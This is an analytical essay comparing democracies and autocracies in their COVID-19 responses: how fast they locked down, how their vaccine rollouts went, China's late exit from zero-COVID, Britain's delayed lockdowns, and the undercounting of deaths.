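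A country nine points more democratic than another, a difference of one standard deviation among these countries, was about 43% less likely to act on any given day. The estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for a single point runs from a 12% reduction to a 0.1% reduction, so the true effect could be very large or close to zero. Most of the gap came from school and workplace closures.

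Piazza and Stronko (2020), in *Democrats, Authoritarians, and the Coronavirus*, counted the days between a country's 100th case and its strictest set of measures. Countries that the American organisation Freedom House rates as "free" took five to six days longer than the others, in an ordinary regression that adjusted for wealth, population, region, case numbers and other factors. The measures were about equally strict in both groups.

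Timing governments by their strictest measures makes one that acts early look slow if it adds another restriction two months later. In the list of 89 countries timed this way, China comes last, at 67 days, although it had locked down Wuhan in January. The date recorded for China must be that of some later tightening, in March or after. The list also leaves out any country that closed down early enough to stay below 100 cases.

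*Rights and Deaths* (Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski, 2020) examines how far the virus had spread when governments closed schools and workplaces, banned public meetings and ordered people to stay at home. Democracies reacted more slowly than autocracies, and the most established democracies were particularly slow. The researchers conclude that governments find it difficult to encroach on well-entrenched rights. Once the threat of death became severe enough, however, many democracies took the same measures as autocracies. Reactions also varied so much among democracies that the researchers could not explain the differences.

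Chiplunkar and Das (2021) describe a similar change over time. In their index, which combines many measures, democracies began with looser rules than autocracies, then caught up and overtook them as cases rose. Researchers who looked only at the days around the first case would therefore find democracies behind, but might not if they looked later.

### Evidence that regime type made no difference

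*Institutional and cultural determinants of speed of government responses during COVID-19 pandemic* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2021) measured how quickly each country's stringency index rose from 1 January 2020. It expressed each day's index as a share of the country's own maximum, divided that share by the number of days since the start, and averaged the results. In regressions covering 71 countries, an extra point on a ten-point democracy scale was associated with a speed about 0.014 higher. That difference is tiny compared with the standard deviation of speed across countries, which was 0.3, and it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

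Culture was a better predictor. Governments responded more slowly in individualistic societies, where people put more weight on personal freedom than on duties to a group. But the speed measure compares each country's restrictions with that country's own maximum, so a government that quickly imposes light restrictions and stops there scores as well as one that imposes a full lockdown on the same dates.

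The most exhaustive search for a difference is a 2023 event history study of 186 countries. It covered eight restrictions, from school closures to travel bans, and three kinds of economic support, and it treated each level of severity separately. It measured response times from 30 January 2020, when the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. The researchers then repeated the analysis measuring from each country's first case, and with different regime classifications and control variables, for a total of 3,696 models.

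Researchers expected autocracies to impose restrictions faster but found almost no sign of it. Among the few differences, closed autocracies were quicker than liberal democracies to impose the strictest workplace closures, but all the less democratic regimes seemed slower to make cancelling public events compulsory. These results rule out a large and general authoritarian advantage more convincingly than a small one, because dividing the data among four regime types and several levels of severity leaves some estimates based on few events.

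### Evidence that democracies were faster

Cronert (2022), in *Precaution and proportionality in pandemic politics*, studied school closures in 170 countries. He measured the time each country took to close its schools from 28 January 2020, the day after China, Hong Kong and Mongolia closed theirs, so he excluded those three. He compared the Oxford dates with UNESCO's and checked the original sources wherever the two disagreed.

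Cronert used event history analysis and compared only countries that had reported their first case on the same day. He also adjusted for region, reported domestic cases, the spread of the virus nearby, and the quality of public administration. An extra point on the electoral democracy index, here running from 0 to 10, raised the daily chance of closing schools by about 35%. A country as democratic as Chile closed its schools 8 to 11 days sooner than one with Turkey's score.

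Greater state capacity, by contrast, delayed closures. Countries with an administration as effective as Italy's closed about eight days later than those with one like Egypt's, other things being equal. Democracies' lead over authoritarian states was 12 to 16 days where the administration was weak and five to seven days where it was strong.

*Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns* (Hallerberg and Wehner, 2025) covers 188 countries and also finds that democracies locked down faster. It compares the effect of political institutions with that of individual leaders. According to the Hertie School, where Hallerberg teaches, an earlier version of the research found no link between a leader's scientific training and the speed of the first lockdown, although some commentators in 2020 had credited Angela Merkel's response to her doctorate in quantum chemistry. Leaders' gender and populism had no systematic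 effect either.

Five of these studies differ in almost every choice a researcher can make:

| Study | Countries | What it timed | Start of the clock | Method | Result for democracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebhatu and colleagues | 36 (OECD) | Five nationwide measures | First reported case | Event history | Slower: 6% lower daily chance per point (0–100) |
| Piazza and Stronko | 89 listed | Strictest set of measures | 100th reported case | Regression on days | Slower: 5–6 days |
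| Chen and colleagues | 71 | Rise in stringency index | 1 January | Regression on a speed score | No significant difference |
| 186-country study | 186 | Eleven measures, by severity | 30 January, or first case | Event history | Almost no difference |
| Cronert | 170 | First school closure | 28 January | Event history | Faster: 8–11 days |

### Two clocks, two rankings

Whether response time is counted from the virus's arrival or from the first reported case can reverse a ranking. Suppose the virus reaches an autocracy and a neighbouring democracy on 1 February. The autocracy's hospitals test few patients and its officials delay releasing the first results, so it reports no case until 8 March. It closes its schools on 18 March. The democracy tests widely, reports its first case on 3 February and closes its schools on 12 March. Counted from the virus's arrival, the democracy is six days faster.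 Counted from the first reported case, the autocracy is faster, taking 10 days to the democracy's 38.

| | First reported case | Schools close | Days since first reported case | Days since 28 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 8 March | 18 March | 10 | 50 |
| Democracy | 3 February | 12 March | 38 | 44 |

The virus reached the autocracy and the democracy on the same day, but the autocracy locked down six days after the democracy did. Counting from reported cases makes the autocracy look almost four times as fast, because it failed to find or admit its cases.

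In an extreme case, Turkmenistan's government banned doctors from diagnosing COVID-19 and arrested people for discussing the outbreak, according to VoxEU, an economic policy site. Response time can't be measured from the first reported case if a country never reports one. Cronert had to leave out Turkmenistan, North Korea and Tajikistan because they had no usable case data.

Counting the days from a country's first case to its response can mislead even when governments report cases honestly. Almost 80% of OECD countries adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March, however long they had already had the virus. If two governments close their schools on the same day, the one that found its first case three weeks earlier appears three weeks slower. The count then mostly reflects when the virus arrived, and it makes countries with many foreign travellers and good laboratories look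 slower.

Counting from a fixed calendar date has the opposite problem, because the count starts on the same day for a remote island as for a country with crowded airports. The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu closed their schools more than 200 days before their first cases. They had heard the warning by 28 January, but they faced a much less urgent threat than Italy did.

This is why Cronert compared countries that reported their first case on the same day. That comparison still relies on honest reporting, but the results held when he assumed that the most autocratic and least capable states had reported their cases a week late and missed half of them. If some governments hid much more, the true gap is probably larger, because an autocracy that concealed its early cases had the virus for longer than the data show and so responded more slowly than it appears to have.

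The clock cannot account for all of the disagreement, however. The 186-country study used both kinds and found no clear difference with either.

### Rich countries, and measures that are easy to take

The OECD contains almost no autocracies. Its members averaged 83 out of 100 on the electoral index in Sebhatu and colleagues' data, with Turkey and Hungary as low outliers. When the researchers reduced the influence of extreme scores, the effect of democracy became stronger. Their finding is therefore mostly about differences between stronger and weaker democracies. Even if it is correct, it may be of little use for comparing a democracy such as Denmark with an autocracy such as Vietnam.

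A worldwide sample adds autocracies, but also many poor countries with weak hospitals, which had good reason to lock down early because they could not have treated a wave of patients. A comparison that ignores income or state capacity may therefore mistake the effects of poverty for effects of regime type. Adjusting for other differences between countries removed one apparent effect in the 186-country study, whose simplest models had suggested that autocracies were significantly slower to introduce economic stimulus packages.

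The results also depend on which measure is compared. Closing schools is one of the easiest drastic steps for a government to take, since most countries have no law fixing the school calendar and officials routinely cancel classes in bad weather. When Cronert extended his analysis to other restrictions, he found broadly similar patterns, except that democracies were no quicker to order people to stay at home. Chen and colleagues found that more democratic countries were significantly slower on only one of the measures they compared, closing public transport. Democracies thus seem to have had less of an advantage, or none, when a measure restricted people's movement more severely.

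Cronert tested three measures of political constraint: an index of checks on the government, whether the country had a presidential system, and how much power its regions held. None predicted when schools closed. That counts against the idea that vetoes slow every decision in an emergency. But a minister who can close schools by decree has no veto to overcome, so the result may not apply to emergencies in which a government needs a new law or budget.

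An index that combines many measures doesn't depend on one unusual policy, but it can hide opposite effects. If a democracy closes its schools a week earlier than an autocracy but stops its buses a week later, the index may show no difference.

### Following the neighbours

The OECD countries differed widely in their hospitals, their age structure and how far the virus had spread, yet they acted at almost the same time. To test whether governments were copying each other, Sebhatu and colleagues counted how many countries in the same region had already adopted each measure. Each earlier adoption raised a country's daily chance of adopting the measure by 32%, while the country's own death rate was a poor predictor.

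More democratic countries were also more responsive to their neighbours. By the model's estimates, one more adoption in the region raised the daily chance of adoption by about a fifth in a country with a democracy score of 74 and by about half in one with a score of 92. The most democratic countries were therefore furthest behind when no neighbour had acted. The gap shrank with each neighbour that acted and would have disappeared after about ten. This is consistent with the late catching-up that Chiplunkar and Das describe.

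Copying is hard to distinguish from a common reaction to the same news. Neighbouring countries exchange travellers, so they may close their schools in the same week because the virus has reached them all. Policy adoptions in a country's own region predicted its behaviour better than adoptions across the whole OECD, which supports copying, but the same pattern would appear if neighbours were reacting to the same regional outbreak.

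If governments copied each other, the 170 that watched the same television pictures from Italy did not make 170 independent decisions. The studies' margins of error may then be too small, and one or two governments that locked down early may have set the timing for a whole region.

### Which results deserve the most weight

Cronert's study is the best guide to whether autocracies closed schools first. It covers almost the whole world, gives every country the same starting date and uses dates he checked against several sources. It compares countries that the virus reached at about the same time, according to their own reports. Removing any single country does not change the result. Hallerberg and Wehner reach a similar conclusion about lockdowns with a design that addresses the risk that the response itself altered the conditions used to explain it.

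The 186-country study is the main reason for caution. It tested thousands of combinations of measures and methods and found hardly any difference between regimes. Together, the worldwide studies make it unlikely that autocracies were generally quicker to decide. Democracies may have been about a week faster at closing schools, but there is less reason to think they were faster at everything.

Piazza and Stronko's result deserves the least weight, because the date of a government's strictest measures is a poor guide to when it began to act. Sebhatu and colleagues' study is more careful, and its evidence that rich democracies waited for their neighbours to act is valuable. But its finding about speed relies on counting days from each country's first case and on a group of countries that are nearly all democratic. All of these studies are observational, so unmeasured differences between countries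 could explain part of their results.

### Elections can hurry leaders or hold them back

One possible reason democracies would be faster is that elected leaders fear being blamed for deaths. Voters seldom seem to reward leaders for averting a disaster they can't see, but by March 2020 they could see this one happening in Italy. Danish politicians, anxious to avoid a similar disaster, overrode their health authorities' more gradual approach.

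Cronert tested this explanation by splitting democracy into competition, measured mainly by the size of the largest party, and participation, measured by turnout and referendums. Only competition predicted earlier school closures, which suggests that elections speed up a government's response only when the government could lose them. In his estimates, a democracy resembling Spain closes its schools four to seven days before a closed autocracy resembling Iran. An electoral autocracy like Belarus, where many people vote but the opposition has little chance, takes as long as the closed autocracy or slightly longer.

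Other researchers find that upcoming elections made leaders more reluctant to act. Murray, Parker and Wong (2020), in *Election Politics and Health Policy during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, report that national policies were 34% looser when a president or prime minister faced an election within three months of the initial outbreak, and 23% looser when the election was within six months. They suggest that these leaders feared voters would punish them for the economic damage. Among American governors, party mattered more than the date of the next election. Pulejo and Querubín (2020), in *Electoral Concerns Reduce Restrictive Measures During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, reach a similar conclusion about the effect of elections.

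Both findings can be true because Cronert compares leaders who could lose office with leaders who could not, while Murray and colleagues compare elected leaders whose next elections were near or far away. A prime minister with three years left before an election, unlike one with three months left, can expect the economy to recover before anyone votes. Early lockdowns were popular at first. A survey that Cronert cites found that people in Western Europe who had already experienced a lockdown reported 4% more support for the prime minister's party than people who had not.

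Expert advisers could weaken the pressure on politicians to act quickly. Cronert found that democracies lost some of their speed advantage where professional agencies had more influence over policy. Hallerberg and Wehner found that countries with a medical doctor as health minister were less likely to lock down, perhaps because elected leaders who wanted to wait could share the blame for a delay with a respected expert.

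### Strict rules and actual movement

All these studies date the government's order, which is not yet a working lockdown if people ignore it.

*Covid-19 and the future of democracy* (Frey, Presidente and Chen, 2025) compared the strictness of governments' rules with how much people reduced their movements. Autocracies tended to impose stricter rules, but the same kind of measure reduced movement more in democracies, which suggests that autocracies' greater power to command did not bring greater compliance. Countries with collectivist cultures also achieved larger reductions than individualistic ones.

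A fall in movement doesn't reveal why people stayed at home, so the difference has other possible explanations. People in a country with a free press may have stayed at home because they had read about the danger, whether or not they were ordered to. Democracies are also richer on average, and office workers can stay at home more easily than street vendors who need each day's earnings.

Tightening restrictions quickly may achieve little if people do not trust the government. Chen and colleagues found that countries whose restrictions tightened faster generally had fewer confirmed cases and deaths a year later, but they found no such link in individualistic countries where few people trusted the government. That group contained only 24 countries, so the result is tentative.

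### When waiting was a choice

A late school closure could be a sign of indecision or part of a plan. Singapore began looking for sick travellers from Wuhan on 2 January 2020, before almost any other country had acted, but it kept its schools open until 75 days after its first case. Its education minister explained that the country still had other options, unlike many countries that were forced into sudden closures. Ranking governments by when they closed schools would therefore place Singapore among the slowest, even though it was one of the earliest to respond.

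El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, announced a three-week school closure on 11 March, before the country had reported any cases. He argued that if Germany was not prepared for a pandemic, El Salvador certainly was not. A state that cannot trace infections has to close early or risk losing control, while a more capable one can try milder measures first. In Cronert's data, countries with more effective governments closed their schools later but introduced testing and contact tracing sooner.

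Early school closures deprived children of teaching and kept nurses and doctors with young children at home just as hospitals needed them. Sebhatu and colleagues warn that governments that copied their neighbours may have locked down before they needed to, and then found it harder to keep people's cooperation when the virus spread.

But a capable government can also wait too long. Britain was among the first countries in Europe to test and trace and among the last to impose disruptive measures. On 12 March Boris Johnson said that, according to his scientific advisers, closing schools could do more harm than good. Six days later, with cases climbing, his government announced that it would close schools. If infections were doubling every three days, they quadrupled in that time. His chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, later testified that he had been frightened to press for an earlier change of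 course because he might have been wrong and caused a disaster in the winter.

A government that closes too much or too early can still reverse the decision. The 186-country study also found that autocracies were no slower than democracies to lift their restrictions. But its data ended in June 2021, when many countries still had restrictions, including China, which kept its zero-COVID policy for another year and a half.

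## China's vaccines and its exit from zero-COVID

China tried to eliminate every COVID-19 outbreak until December 2022, a year after the contagious Omicron variant made this far more expensive. It then dropped most of its controls within days, and more than a million people probably died over the next two months. Millions of its oldest citizens were still unprotected, although China had begun vaccinating people sooner than almost any other country.

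### Vaccinating before the final trials

Small early trials test whether a vaccine is safe and provokes an immune response. In the final trial, called phase 3, thousands of people receive either the vaccine or a placebo, and researchers count how many in each group fall ill. A vaccine's efficacy is the percentage by which it lowers the rate of illness. In the phase 3 trial of Russia's Sputnik V, 16 of 14,964 vaccinated people fell ill, compared with 62 of 4,902 who received the placebo, an efficacy of about 92%.

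Russia's health ministry registered Sputnik V on 11 August 2020, after tests on 76 people and before the final trial had begun. China's military had approved CanSino's vaccine for its own personnel in June. On 22 July, the Chinese government began an emergency programme that gave vaccines from Sinopharm, a state-owned company, and Sinovac, a private one, to health workers, border staff and others at high risk. Both companies had only just started their final trials, which they ran abroad because China had too few infections to test a vaccine at home. By November, Sinopharm said almost a million people had received its vaccines under the programme.

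The United States tried to save time without skipping the final trial. A company normally expands production only once it knows that its vaccine works. Under Operation Warp Speed, announced on 15 May 2020, the American government paid for factories and doses while trials were still running, and accepted that it would lose the money if a vaccine failed. It committed up to $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which American regulators never authorised. Pfizer paid for its own development, but the government agreed to buy $1.95 billion worth of doses if regulators authorised the vaccine.

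President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November. On 6 October, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance that made this impossible by asking companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose. Trump called the guidance a political hit job. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine, developed with the German company BioNTech, on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

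| Vaccine | First use or approval outside trials | Participants in final trial | Efficacy against symptomatic illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinopharm (Beijing) | July 2020 | 40,382, shared with a second Sinopharm vaccine | 78% |
| Sinovac's CoronaVac | July 2020 | 12,396 in Brazil; 10,218 in Turkey | 51% in Brazil; 84% in Turkey |
| Sputnik V | August 2020 | 21,977 | 92% |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | December 2020 | 43,548 | 95% |
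| Moderna | December 2020 | 30,420 | 94% |

The efficacy figures are not strictly comparable. The Brazilian trial enrolled health workers, who were often exposed to the virus, and counted very mild illness, which vaccines are worse at preventing. But the two results for CoronaVac show why a small early trial can't replace a large final one. When China began using the vaccine, nobody knew whether it would prevent half of all cases or nearly all of them.

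### What the early start was worth

Russia registered its vaccine four months before the United States authorised one, but it could make few doses in 2020 and lost nearly all of that lead in implementation. Moscow began vaccinating teachers, doctors and social workers on 5 December, only three days before Britain gave its first doses and nine days before the United States did.

Sputnik V seems to have worked well, but in a February 2021 poll by the Levada Centre, an independent pollster, 62% of Russians said they did not want it. At the end of June, Vladimir Putin said that 23 million of Russia's 146 million people had been vaccinated. Many Russians distrusted their health system before the pandemic, so Russia's early registration of the vaccine can explain only part of this. The early registration also did little to help the vaccine's reputation abroad. Scientists who noticed inconsistencies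 in the published trial results asked for the underlying data and did not get them, and neither the World Health Organization nor the European Union's regulator ever approved the vaccine. Russia had about a million excess deaths by the end of 2021, most of them after the vaccine became available.

The American decision to wait also had a downside. About 130,000 Americans died of COVID-19 between the day Russia registered Sputnik V and the day the FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine. Earlier authorisation could have prevented only a small share of these deaths, because few doses existed yet. Distribution was also slow, and the government vaccinated about 3 million people by the end of December, when it had aimed for 20 million.

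China benefited mainly abroad, where it supplied more than a billion doses in 2021 while rich democracies kept most of theirs. At home, early vaccination protected few people because the virus was hardly circulating, and it also created a problem that took two years to appear. Sinopharm's final trial included few people over 60, so the authorities at first offered vaccines mainly to adults under 60. By contrast, 42% of the participants in Pfizer's trial were over 55, and most Western countries vaccinated their oldest citizens first.

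### Zero-COVID before Omicron

After the Wuhan lockdown, the government responded to each new outbreak by testing entire cities, tracing contacts, isolating everyone infected and confining whole districts. *Navigating the dual dilemma between lives, rights and livelihoods* puts the official death toll at under 5,000 before December 2021. China's economy grew by 2.2% in 2020, making it one of the few countries whose economy grew that year.

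Independent evidence supports the claim that the policy saved lives. Liu and colleagues, using death registers, reported in the *BMJ* in 2021 that mortality in Wuhan was 56% higher than expected in the first three months of 2020. In the rest of China it was slightly lower than expected, probably because the restrictions also prevented other infections and road accidents. Officials undercounted deaths in Wuhan, but they had not hidden a nationwide wave. For nearly two years, most Chinese people also lived with fewer restrictions than people in Europe, because outbreaks were local and short.

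This success made vaccination seem less urgent. Old people in cities without the virus weighed possible side effects against a disease nobody nearby had caught. Officials could lose their posts over an outbreak but rarely over a low vaccination rate.

### Why Omicron raised the price

Controls end an outbreak only if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would otherwise infect *R* people, the controls must prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of infections. For the original virus, with an *R* of about 3, that is 67%. For Omicron in a population without immunity, *R* may have been about 9, which would raise the share to 89%. People infected with Omicron also passed it on sooner, often without having symptoms, so contact tracers had less time to act.

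On 26 March 2022, a member of Shanghai's expert group on the epidemic said the city could not lock down because its economy mattered too much to the country. Two days later, the city locked down its eastern half. It planned to test everyone there within four days and then do the same in the western half. Instead, most of its 25 million residents stayed confined until 1 June, and many ran short of food. In April, the bank Nomura estimated that 45 Chinese cities with 373 million people were under full or partial lockdown.

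China's output fell by 2.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022, while Singapore's rose by 1.5% and South Korea's by 0.7%, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited in *Navigating the dual dilemma*. China scored 79 that June on an index of lockdown severity from 0 to 100, compared with 32 for Singapore and 14 for South Korea.

### The unprotected old and the missing mRNA vaccines

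The vaccines from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna use messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make a viral protein. China's main vaccines contain inactivated virus and provoke a weaker immune response. The Chinese company Fosun had held the rights to sell BioNTech's vaccine in China since March 2020. In July 2021 Fosun said an expert panel had finished reviewing the vaccine, but the regulator never approved it for general use on the mainland. In November 2022 the government agreed to make it available to foreigners living there.

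Beijing never fully explained why it did not approve foreign mRNA vaccines. State media had disparaged mRNA vaccines as part of a wider campaign against the West, which would have made approval embarrassing. The government also wanted Chinese companies to master the technology. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2022 that Moderna had refused a Chinese request to hand over the recipe for its vaccine as a condition of selling it there. China approved its first domestic mRNA vaccine in March 2023, after the main wave of infections had passed.

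China's refusal to use foreign vaccines such as BioNTech's probably mattered less than its failure to vaccinate the old. In Hong Kong, two doses of BioNTech's vaccine prevented 89% of severe or fatal cases among people over 60, and two doses of CoronaVac prevented 70%. Three doses of either prevented about 98%. China could therefore have protected most of its old people by giving them three doses of the vaccines it already had.

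By 28 November 2022, 66% of Chinese people over 80 had completed the basic vaccine course and 40% had also received a booster. The age group numbered about 36 million, so some 12 million had not completed the basic course and more than 21 million had no booster. Many older people feared side effects, and doctors often advised those with chronic illnesses against vaccination, even though the virus was most dangerous to them.

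In early 2022, Omicron killed more than 9,000 of Hong Kong's 7.4 million people in a few months, most of them old and not fully vaccinated. The same death rate in mainland China would mean about 1.7 million deaths. A team led by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published a more careful projection in *Nature Medicine* on 10 May. They estimated that if China let Omicron spread, 1.55 million people would die and the demand for intensive care would reach almost 16 times the number of beds. They also calculated that vaccinating the old and making antiviral drugs widely available could cut deaths to roughly the level of an ordinary flu season.

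### Seven months to change course

The Fudan projection could be used to argue for keeping zero-COVID, since ending it at once would have been deadly. It was also an argument for using the time under the policy to protect older people. The government did this slowly, and the share of people over 80 with a booster rose only from 20% to 40% between March and November.

Open criticism of zero-COVID was dangerous. On 5 May 2022, Xi Jinping and the party's other top leaders ordered officials to fight any speech that distorted, doubted or rejected the policy. When Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, said five days later that it was not sustainable, censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media. The party had presented zero-COVID as proof that its system was superior to Western democracy, and Xi as the commander of a people's war against the virus. As *Navigating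 the dual dilemma* points out, abandoning the policy would have implied criticism of him. He was also preparing for the party congress of October 2022, which gave him a third term as leader.

On 11 November the government shortened quarantine and told local officials to stop excessive testing. On 24 November an apartment fire killed ten people in Urumqi, which had been under lockdown for more than three months. Many people believed that barriers had delayed the rescue. Protests began in Urumqi the next day and spread to Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan and other cities, where some demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper to mock censorship. On 7 December the government ended most compulsory testing, allowed people with mild infections to isolate at home and limited the use of lockdowns.

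| First good evidence that the policy needed to change | Time to correct |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2022: Shanghai's lockdown begins | 254 days |
| 10 May 2022: the Fudan projection appears | 211 days |
| 25 November 2022: the protests begin | 12 days |

The second row fits the definition of correction best, because by May the government had seen the results in Hong Kong and Shanghai, and Chinese scientists had published the alternative. Counting from the protests measures how fast the leadership reacted to unrest, and it makes China look quick to correct itself even though the evidence had been available for half a year.

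The protests may not have been decisive either. The government had begun to relax its rules two weeks earlier, and new infections reached a record of about 40,000 a day on 27 November, so the controls were already failing. Local governments were also running out of money for testing. According to European officials, Xi told the European Council's president, Charles Michel, on 1 December that the protesters were mostly frustrated students and that Omicron was less deadly. Because these pressures to relax the rules coincided, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

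No legislature or court had to approve the reversal, and the new rules took effect almost immediately, as the theory of veto players predicts. But the government had announced a new campaign to vaccinate older people only eight days earlier. Hospitals had few antiviral drugs, pharmacies ran out of fever medicine, and winter had begun. The chief epidemiologist of China's disease control centre said that about 80% of the population had been infected by 21 January 2023.

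### How many people died after the reversal

For the first month, the authorities reported a few dozen deaths because they counted only people who died of respiratory failure caused by the virus. On 14 January they announced 59,938 deaths in hospitals since 8 December, and by 9 February the hospital total had passed 83,000. Both figures excluded people who died at home.

Outside estimates are at least fifteen times higher. A 2023 modeling study in *Emerging Infectious Diseases* estimated 1.41 million deaths between December and February, with a likely range of 1.14 to 1.73 million. In *JAMA Network Open*, Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in December and January. They counted obituaries of current and retired staff at three Chinese universities, then used internet searches for words such as "crematorium" to extend the result to the rest of the country. University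 staff are not typical of China's population, and the range of uncertainty is wide, from 0.71 to 4.43 million.

The two central estimates work out to about 100 to 130 deaths per 100,000 people. By February 2023, the United States had reported 339 deaths per 100,000 and Britain 323. China probably lost fewer people per head over the whole pandemic than either country, even with its badly prepared exit. Its early decisions and its controls in 2020 and 2021 saved many lives, but it changed course too late to keep all of that benefit.

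### How others left strict control

South Korea never aimed for zero infections. It announced a gradual reopening in late October 2021, halted it in December when hospitals filled up, and lifted most restrictions on 18 April 2022. By the time Omicron peaked in March, almost nine in ten Koreans over 60 had received a booster, compared with about two thirds in China eight months later. The death toll was heavy, passing 10,000 in mid-March and reaching about 25,000 by mid-year in a population of 52 million, but hospitals mostly coped.

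Singapore changed course more hesitantly. Its ministers proposed living with the virus in June 2021, tightened the rules again when the Delta variant spread, and recommitted to reopening in October. In December it began charging COVID-19 patients who were unvaccinated by choice for their treatment. The government had earlier failed to listen to civic groups, which spent years warning about conditions in migrant workers' dormitories before a huge outbreak there in the spring of 2020. *Navigating the dual dilemma* attributes this failure to a system that holds elections but largely ignores outside voices. Once the outbreak was visible, however, the government imposed a partial lockdown and had the spread under control within weeks.

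New Zealand had followed an elimination strategy much like China's. It locked down the whole country on 17 August 2021 over a single Delta case. The outbreak in Auckland did not end, and on 4 October, 48 days into the lockdown, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced that the country would gradually give up elimination. Fewer than half of those eligible had received two vaccine doses by then, so the government kept Auckland closed while it vaccinated more people. It replaced lockdowns with milder rules in December, when nearly 90% of people aged 12 and over had two doses, and reopened the borders in stages in 2022. New Zealand had fewer deaths across 2020 and 2021 than in normal times.

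Vietnam, a one-party state like China, is an important exception to the apparent pattern in these cases that more democratic countries correct themselves better. It had contained the virus almost completely until Delta overwhelmed Ho Chi Minh City in mid-2021. On 11 October its government formally replaced zero-COVID with what it called safe and flexible adaptation, a week after New Zealand's announcement and 14 months before China's reversal. Vietnam depended heavily on exports, and its leaders had not tied the policy to one man's reputation. Singapore, an electoral autocracy, also abandoned zero-COVID well before China. One-party rule alone therefore can't explain China's delay. The concentration of authority and prestige in a single leader, whom nobody could safely contradict, fits the evidence better.

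### Britain's lost week

Democracies also persisted with mistakes. In early March 2020 the British government planned to slow the virus rather than suppress it. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had estimated and that hospitals might be overwhelmed, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. On 16 March the government advised people to reduce contact, and on 23 March, ten days after the danger had become clear, it ordered a lockdown.

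The inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have started a week earlier. In her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, the inquiry's chair, Hallett, calls February 2020 "a lost month". She cites modelling that suggests an earlier lockdown would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. She adds that a compulsory lockdown might not have been necessary if the government had introduced its milder measures sooner.

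The estimate of 23,000 lives comes from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, whose projections had helped persuade the government to lock down. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that the researchers Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as fact. Using a model is not in itself a flaw, since any estimate of what would have happened needs one, but the result depends on how much the compulsory order achieved. The statistician Simon Wood has estimated that fatal infections were already falling before 23 March because people had changed their behaviour. If so, an earlier order would have saved fewer than 23,000 lives, though earlier advice could still have saved many.

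The government repeated this mistake that autumn, when it had far better data and a second wave was foreseeable. Its scientific advisers recommended a short "circuit breaker" lockdown on 21 September 2020, but England's second lockdown didn't begin until 5 November, 45 days later. Hallett calls the repetition of the earlier failings "inexcusable". Vetoes can't explain the delay, because Boris Johnson had a majority of 80 in Parliament and the inquiry found that he often sidelined his cabinet.

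Vetoes mattered in Northern Ireland, where unionist and nationalist parties share power and can block one another. Its ministers extended restrictions for one week, let them lapse for another and then reimposed them for two. Cases rose by 25% during the lapse. Scotland quickly imposed strict measures against local outbreaks and avoided a national lockdown that autumn. It shares a national parliament with England and Northern Ireland, which suggests that the choices of particular leaders mattered as much as the type of regime.

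Britain took much longer to establish officially what had gone wrong than to correct it. Johnson announced the inquiry in May 2021, and it received its final terms of reference in June 2022, according to the law blog post *Covid-19 Inquiry* (ObiterJ, 2025). It heard 166 witnesses on political decision-making in 2023 and 2024. It published its second report on 20 November 2025, five years and eight months after the lockdown began (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). Johnson had resigned as prime minister in 2022 after a series of scandals, including one over parties in Downing Street during lockdowns.

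An inquiry this slow can help only in the next pandemic. During this one, it helped that scientists, journalists and opposition politicians could criticise the British government as events unfolded. In 2021 the government delayed lifting restrictions until more people had been vaccinated, which Hallett accepts as evidence that it had learned something. China has held no comparable public inquiry. In February 2023, its leadership declared the country's handling of the pandemic a decisive victory and a miracle in human history.

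### Counting the dead by regime type

Official death counts made autocracies look far more successful than democracies. In *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, Knutsen and Kolvani (2022) compared reported deaths up to late September 2021 with *The Economist*'s estimates of excess mortality. They separated democracies from autocracies at 0.5 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index.

| Deaths per 100,000 people | Officially reported | Excess deaths not reported as COVID-19 | Total excess deaths |
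|---|---|---|---|
| More democratic countries | 116 | 51 | 167 |
| More autocratic countries | 39 | 152 | 191 |

Democracies reported three times as many deaths as autocracies, but their actual number of deaths was probably slightly lower. Across all countries, the link between democracy and excess deaths is weak, with a correlation of −0.11. It is clearer among high-capacity states, where democracies had fewer deaths. A democratic government with a weak administration may want to save lives and report honestly but be unable to do either.

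A gap between reported and excess deaths does not prove that a government lied. Peru, a democracy, at first counted only people who had tested positive, although it had few tests. When it widened its definition, its official toll rose from 69,342 to 180,764, close to the estimates of excess deaths. Excess mortality also includes people who died because hospitals were full, and a drop in deaths from flu or traffic accidents during lockdowns can offset some COVID-19 deaths in the total.

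Some gaps between excess deaths and official COVID-19 deaths are too large for these explanations. In Belarus, hackers obtained passport records showing that excess deaths between March 2020 and March 2021 were about 14 times the official COVID-19 toll. Tanzania's president declared his country free of the virus in May 2020, and estimated excess deaths there are more than 1,000 times the official count. Russia had about three times as many excess deaths as reported COVID-19 deaths by November 2020, according to the government's own mortality statistics.

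Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?*, tested whether factors other than falsification could explain why autocracies had a larger gap between excess deaths and reported COVID-19 deaths. The gap was still larger on average after they adjusted for infection rates, age, vaccination, income, government effectiveness and the strictness of restrictions. They argue that all governments want to appear successful, but democratic governments have less opportunity to falsify the figures because independent agencies collect them and journalists check them. Undercounting can also lead to more deaths, since people who think the disease is mild take fewer precautions.

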